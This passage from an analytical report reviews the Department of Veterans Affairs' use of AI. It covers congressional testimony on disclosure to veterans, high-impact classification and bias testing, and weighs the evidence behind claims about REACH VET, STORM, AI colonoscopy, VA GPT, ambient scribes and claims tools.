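Rosendale wanted the VA to tell each veteran when AI analyzed their data, and to ask for consent. In January 2024 he asked whether it did so, and Stephania Griffin, VHA's privacy director, said it did not. Federal privacy law requires the VA to explain how it uses and shares patients' data, but is neutral about technology, so the VA doesn't have to give separate notice when it uses a computer model. She thought the VA's governance bodies should look at the question more closely.

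Alterovitz described two exceptions. Veterans in research studies signed consent forms, and the VA was trying out "model cards", short explanations of an AI tool with separate versions for patients and doctors. He pointed to the inventory on the VA's website for other tools in operation. He conceded that the department had no consistent process for disclosure.

Rosendale worried about software that searched clinical notes for signs of suicide risk. He asked whether veterans knew about it, and whether knowing would affect what they told their doctors. He also feared that false alarms could lead to veterans losing freedoms, including gun ownership. If a veteran could lose something because of a model's output, the case for telling them about the model is strong, but telling them might also lead some veterans to hide the signs it is meant to find.

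In February Rosendale asked when the VA would have a procedure for notice and consent. Worthington gave no date. He said he was working with VHA's ethicists, and that they thought the inventory should be the basis for disclosure. But he admitted it was "a pretty technical document" and would need work before patients could understand it. Rosendale replied that using AI on veterans without telling them was "dangerous" and "dishonest".

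Some AI arrives inside products the VA already uses, such as medical devices. Hospitals don't ask for separate consent to every piece of software in a scanner. Worthington suggested that existing standards of care and disclosure might cover some of these cases, and that the ethicists would have to work out which ones needed something new.

This is a fair argument against asking for consent every time, but it doesn't make the inventory a good substitute for notice. A veteran would first have to know that the list exists. By reading it, they could learn that the VA has a model for predicting overdoses, but not whether the model has scored them or what anyone did with the score.

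The answer had hardly changed by September 2025, when Budzinski asked how the VA informed veterans about AI they would never see directly, such as tools for deciding benefits. Worthington said that when there was no personal interaction in which to explain the AI, the VA relied on publishing its strategy and inventory. She asked whether the VA had any way to draw veterans' attention to those documents. He didn't answer the question, saying instead that the VA was always listening to veterans' feedback. The ambient scribe pilot was an exception, because the VA planned to ask patients to opt in.

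At the same hearing, Ghassemi proposed a middle course modeled on the nutrition label. Before agreeing to care, veterans should be able to see which parts of it came from a model, an academic paper or a clinician's judgment, Ghassemi said. This would mean attaching the information to each individual decision, which the inventory does not do. OMB had by then removed notice of adverse decisions from its minimum practices, so the VA was under less federal pressure to adopt such a system.

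### High-impact uses and bias

Harris testified that 64 percent of the VA's AI uses in 2024, and 72 percent of VHA's, were high-impact. According to Oliverio, the VA classed 215 of the 367 uses in its 2025 inventory as high-impact, or 59 percent. U.S. Medicine reported that 68 percent of VHA's 253 uses were high-impact. The percentages fell, but the number of high-impact uses across the VA rose from roughly 147 to 215. The two years are only loosely comparable because the VA compiled its 2024 list under M-24-10's categories.

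The figures also depend on which uses the VA counts as high-impact. The inspector general found that the VA had classed neither VA GPT nor Microsoft's Copilot Chat as high-impact, although staff were using both in clinical care. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions. M-25-21 partly supports his position, since AI can contribute to a medical decision without being a principal basis for it. But human involvement alone does not exempt a use, and under the memo, AI that affects diagnosis or treatment is presumed to be high-impact. A general assistant may be low-risk when it drafts an email and high-impact when it summarizes a patient's record, so a single label for the whole product will sometimes be wrong.

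Worthington could describe the rules on bias better than the results. In January 2024, Cherfilus-McCormick told him that the VA had struggled to collect data on veterans' race, ethnicity and LGBT+ identity, and asked how it made up for the gaps. He deferred part of the question to a written answer. He added that veterans differ from the rest of the country in gender and other ways, and that researchers had to keep the limits of VA data in mind. The VA can't check whether a model works equally well for different groups if its records don't reliably show who belongs to them.

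She pressed him again in September 2025. He said OMB's rules called for testing before deployment to make sure a model performed well across demographic groups, and for monitoring afterwards. That went further than the text of M-25-21, whose passage on testing doesn't mention demographic groups. When she asked how the VA was doing it, he said that all the owners of AI uses had committed to meeting OMB's standards. He gave no example of a test, or of a model the VA had changed because of one.

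Ghassemi said that researchers could remove bias but would need a different approach for each data set, and that the bias in the VA's data would differ from the bias in a Boston hospital's. If so, a vendor's tests on other patients can't show that a product is fair to veterans, and the VA has to run its own tests.

### The April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to document that their high-impact uses had the minimum safeguards. The deadline was April 3, 2026, about three weeks after Worthington announced his departure and roughly halfway through the twelve months he had set for full compliance.

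He had prepared for a similar deadline under M-24-10, which required its safeguards by December 1, 2024. Worthington (2024) set out the VA's plan that September in *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*. The new memo called for another plan within 180 days, by the end of September 2025. A list kept by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the date January 7, 2026 for both the VA's plan and its AI strategy. But the strategy, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Building the Future* (2025), had come out in October, so the listed date doesn't prove that the plan was late.

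It is unclear whether the VA met the April deadline. OMB asked agencies to keep records and be ready to report them, so an agency could meet or miss the deadline without announcing it. The 2025 inventory does not resolve this, because the VA released it two months before the deadline. MeriTalk and Nextgov/FCW sorted the inventory's uses by stage in their coverage but did not report how many had completed safeguards or waivers.

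Waivers should be easier to trace, since M-25-21 requires an agency to publish a summary of each one or state that it has none. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), a web page from the VA's inspector general, states that the inspector general's office had no waivers for its own AI as of November 2025, but this does not cover the rest of the department.

In January 2026, shortly before the deadline, the inspector general gave reason for doubt by warning that VHA had no formal mechanism "to identify, track, or resolve risks associated with generative AI", Nextgov/FCW reported. VHA could still have completed the paperwork for every use it had classed as high-impact. But as long as the VA left its general chat tools out of that category, that paperwork would not have covered the clinical work staff were doing with those tools.

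## Whether the AI tools delivered what he said

Worthington told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs in September 2025 that the VA's investments in AI were "delivering tangible results". He could draw on published research about the clinical tools, including some randomized studies, and on surveys of staff who used the AI assistants he had given them.

### Predicting suicide risk

Every month, REACH VET's algorithm scores everyone who has had VHA care in the past two years, using their diagnoses, medications, past suicide attempts and use of health services. It flags the 0.1 percent at highest risk at each facility. A coordinator then alerts the veteran's clinician, who reviews the treatment, contacts the veteran and may write a safety plan or arrange closer monitoring.

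Worthington said the program had identified over 130,000 veterans since 2017, improved outpatient care and reduced suicide attempts. Its effects are hard to test because the algorithm flags people when they are doing especially badly, and many of them would improve without the program.

In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by running the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. They compared the people it would have flagged then with those it did flag in 2017 and 2018. In both periods they also tracked veterans just below the cutoff, to allow for other changes in VA care. The study covered 173,313 people.

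Over six months, the flagged veterans completed slightly more outpatient appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits than expected. Their probability of having a documented suicide attempt fell by 5 percentage points more than expected from the comparison groups. Among those without a recent safety plan, the probability of getting one rose by about 8 percentage points.

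These results support what Worthington said, though the size of the effect on attempts is uncertain. The estimated effect was only 2 points before the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the groups had been on somewhat different trends before the algorithm flagged anyone.

The researchers found no effect on deaths. In July 2025, two months before Worthington testified, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy published a longer follow-up with more patients, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*. A hazard ratio below 1 would mean fewer suicides than expected from the comparison groups.

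| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

All three intervals include 1, so the study doesn't show that the program raised or lowered the suicide rate. It could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers calculated they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 percent difference over a year.

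The study doesn't contradict Worthington, because he claimed fewer suicide attempts, not fewer deaths. But VA scientists designed the algorithm to predict deaths by suicide, and Congress should also have heard that VA researchers had just reported no sign that the program reduced them.

The evidence for the algorithm itself is better. In earlier testing, patients in the top risk tier died by suicide at about 30 times the rate of VHA patients overall, but only about 28 in every 10,000 flagged veterans died by suicide in the next six months. A high rate of false alarms is acceptable if a flag leads to a call from a clinician, but it would be much harder to justify if a flag could lead to a veteran losing their guns, as Rosendale feared.

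Outreach may be the weaker part of the program. In December 2018, clinicians tried to contact 86 percent of flagged veterans and reached about 61 percent. McCarthy and colleagues counted everyone the algorithm flagged, including those nobody reached, so they measured the program as the VA ran it. Neither study compared the program with the same outreach to veterans whom clinicians chose without the algorithm. Evan Carey of VHA told the 2025 hearing that the VA had recently updated the model, but a more accurate list won't help veterans whom clinicians don't reach.

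### Opioid risk and the case reviews

STORM, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation, is a dashboard that gives every VA patient with an opioid prescription a risk score for overdose and suicide-related events. It also shows clinicians ways to reduce the risk, such as other treatments for pain. According to Worthington's written statement, STORM had led to case reviews for more than 28,700 veterans over the previous year, "decreasing mortality in high-risk patients by 22 percent."

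He didn't name a source for the 22 percent, but it probably comes from a randomized trial. In *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2023) found lower all-cause mortality when the VA required a team from several disciplines to review high-risk patients.

*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes the trial's design. In March 2018 the VA told its medical centers to review patients with the top 1 percent of risk scores. Centers later had to extend the reviews to the top 5 percent, with random assignment determining whether they did so after 9 months or 15. Researchers could therefore compare similar patients at centers that had extended the reviews and those that had not.

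This is stronger evidence than the VA has for REACH VET. But every center already had STORM, so the trial tested the effect of requiring a review, not of having the model. A hospital that installed the dashboard but skipped the reviews could not expect the same benefit. If the 22 percent does come from this trial, Worthington was wrong to present it as the result of the past year's 28,700 reviews.

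The reviews may also have harmed some patients. *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023), a secondary analysis of the trial, found that mandatory review increased the odds of dying among high-risk patients with a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Subgroup results are less reliable than a trial's main result, but these patients are among those STORM is supposed to protect. The VA would need to know what clinicians changed after the reviews, particularly whether they stopped patients' opioids.

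### AI-assisted colonoscopy

Worthington told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that by February 2024 the VA had spent about $19 million on GI Genius, the polyp-spotting tool, and used it in over 100,000 procedures. In September 2025 he said AI-assisted devices had increased the adenoma detection rate by 21 percent. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous.

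In his written statement, he attributed the figure to "one VA study", which he did not name. A summary of a talk from ASGE, a professional society for endoscopists, also credits the VA's rollout with measurable improvements in detection.

The best evidence came after he left. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and their colleagues (2026) studied VA facilities that had received the devices at random. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 42 facilities had the device, GI Genius, and 97 did not. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points where doctors had the device and fell slightly elsewhere, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's summary, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA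 network, study finds*.

A 4-point rise is a 21 percent increase only if doctors previously found adenomas in about 19 percent of colonoscopies, which would be low by current standards. The real improvement is therefore probably smaller than Worthington's figure. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy*, a meta-analysis of seven randomized trials, found a relative increase of 12 percent.

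Results also vary between doctors. *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a small trial in which three of four physicians had lower detection rates with AI than without it. Each physician had at most 41 patients in either group, so the trial is weak evidence against the much larger VA study.

Worthington's claim about cancer was less well supported. He wrote that higher detection "is associated with" fewer late-stage cancers and lower mortality. When he spoke, he said the devices were "reducing" both. Patients of doctors who find more adenomas do die less often from colorectal cancer, but the additional adenomas found with AI might never have become dangerous. The meta-analysis found no significant difference in the detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to turn into cancer. The VA will have to follow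 patients for years to find out whether the device prevents cancer.

### Surveys of staff

Worthington reported that over 85,000 people, roughly a fifth of the VA's workforce, were using VA GPT for tasks such as drafting emails and summarizing documents. In a survey, users said it saved them an average of 2.5 hours a week, and more than 80 percent agreed that it made them more efficient. He told the hearing that 73 percent could spend more time fully using their professional skills and that 68 percent reported greater job satisfaction.

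Worthington gave a larger figure for GitHub Copilot, which suggests and writes code. More than 2,000 developers at OIT and its contractors used it, and they reported saving over eight hours a week.

These surveys are good evidence that many employees liked the tools. The VA can also use them to learn which jobs the tools suit and where staff need training. They are much weaker evidence of time saved, because most users can only estimate how long an email would have taken without AI. Employees who find a tool useless also tend to stop using it, and then no longer count as users. A user may also save time by producing a longer or less accurate document that a colleague has to fix.

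If all 85,000 users saved 2.5 hours a week, the VA would gain more than 200,000 hours each week, equivalent to over 5,000 full-time employees. Worthington did not make that calculation, but a saving anywhere near that size should show up as shorter waits, smaller backlogs or lower overtime. He gave Congress no figures on any of these for VA GPT. He said developers using Copilot were delivering VA.gov features faster, but not how much faster or whether the code had more faults.

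The VA could have tested the time savings properly. It gave generative AI to its whole workforce over about a year, and it could have randomly chosen which offices got access first, as it did with the STORM reviews. Managers could then have compared the work of offices with and without the tool.

### Chat tools in clinical care

VA GPT was a general office tool, but clinicians also used it with patients' information. In October 2025, a month after Worthington's last hearing, the VA's inspector general began reviewing this use of VA GPT and of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a separate product from GitHub Copilot. The inspector general's first result, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), warned VHA of a "potential patient safety risk". The inspector general did not report that the tools had harmed any patient.

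VA OIG published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared through an app on a site run by Worthington's team. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. The VA did not check the prompts or test what the tools produced from them.

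The inspector general cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documents in which 1.5 percent of the output was fabricated. The researchers rated 44 percent of those errors as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the relevant clinical sentences. The study didn't test the VA's tools, so the VA's error rates could be higher or lower.

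VA officials could not say what their rates were. Staff had no way to label AI-written records so that someone could find them later, and the patient safety reporting system had no category for AI. Inspectors searched that system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. AI could still have contributed to some of the reported harm, because a safety manager might record the harm to a patient without knowing that a chatbot had helped write the note.

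VA AI leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of individual users. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that a clinician can paste into a medical record. The objection is sound, and it shouldn't have surprised Worthington, because his office and the National AI Institute had warned in a July 2023 bulletin that generative AI could seriously harm veterans' privacy and safety. Yet his team and the institute released the tools for clinical use without coordinating with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety.

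The inspector general recommended that VHA define which clinical uses it allows, consider applying the ambient scribe's safeguards to chat tools, and include AI in its patient safety monitoring. John Bartrum, the VA's under secretary for health, agreed to the first recommendation in principle and to the other two in full. He promised guidance on testing, monitoring and training, with penalties for misuse, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. The patient safety center has since joined a VHA committee that assesses AI and is working to add AI to the reporting system.

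### Ambient scribes

The ambient scribe does one of the same jobs, but the VA treated it as high-impact from the start. It drafts a note from a transcript of the visit and suggests billing codes, and the clinician is supposed to check the draft. Note-taking was one of the two subjects of the VA's earlier AI Tech Sprint, and in September 2025 Worthington announced a pilot at ten sites that fall.

Barrett told the hearing that scribes saved providers two or three hours a week on average. Budzinski asked what would count as success in the VA's own pilot. Carey said the VA would assess whether clinicians accepted the tool, how veterans felt about it and how well it performed. Budzinski then asked whether the VA was also measuring the burden on clinicians, and what its targets were. Carey said it was measuring the burden through surveys and other feedback, and offered to send the specifics later.

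The targets matter because a scribe can replace one kind of work with another. Budzinski pointed out that clinicians would have to explain the tool to veterans, check its accuracy and report its faults. A doctor who spends ten minutes correcting a note may have saved no time, even if the software wrote it in seconds.

Barrett asked whether the VA deleted the recordings after transcribing them. Worthington said the VA had procedures for this, but he didn't have the details with him and would send them. The published hearing record contains no answer to Barrett's question or Budzinski's. Asking patients to opt in means less if they can't find out what happens to the recording.

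The VA went ahead with a much larger rollout. *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reported the plan in September 2026. The same month, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* (Pennic, 2026) described a five-year contract under which several vendors can compete for up to $775.72 million in orders. One of them, Abridge, was already used at more than 75 VA medical centers and by thousands of clinicians. Its software worked with both the VA's old health record and the new one, which removes one practical obstacle that had worried legislators.

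This spread is good evidence that the VA can deploy a scribe widely and that clinicians want one, but not that the notes are accurate or that doctors spend less time on them. The contract lets individual hospitals and regional networks place their own orders. That gives them more choice, but it could lead to the patchwork of products that Worthington had said he wanted to avoid.

### Claims automation

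The Veterans Benefits Administration, which decides claims for disability pay and other benefits, had its own automated tools. The one Budzinski criticized at the 2025 hearing, citing the inspector general, was supposed to help staff with claims under the PACT Act, a law that expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. Staff must give each successful claim an effective date, from which the VA owes payment, so a wrong date can lead the VA to pay the veteran too much or too little.

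Budzinski asked Worthington how he would measure the accuracy of the VA's AI tools. He said that each use had an owner and a plan, that VHA colleagues could follow up regularly, and that the health care system was well designed for this kind of monitoring. But her example, a wrong date, came from the benefits side, where VHA's clinical monitoring would not catch it. He did not give an error rate for any claims tool or say what rate would be too high.

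The dispute continued after he left. In July 2026, Robles (2026) reported in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that Democrats were worried about staffing levels and that Budzinski said some employees had told her claims technology was producing incorrect information. Her account doesn't establish how common the errors were. Officials gave assurances that people would remain in charge, but people were already assigning the effective dates when the inspector general found the earlier tool ineffective, so those assurances don't resolve the concern. Human review protects veterans only if claims staff have enough time to check the software's output.
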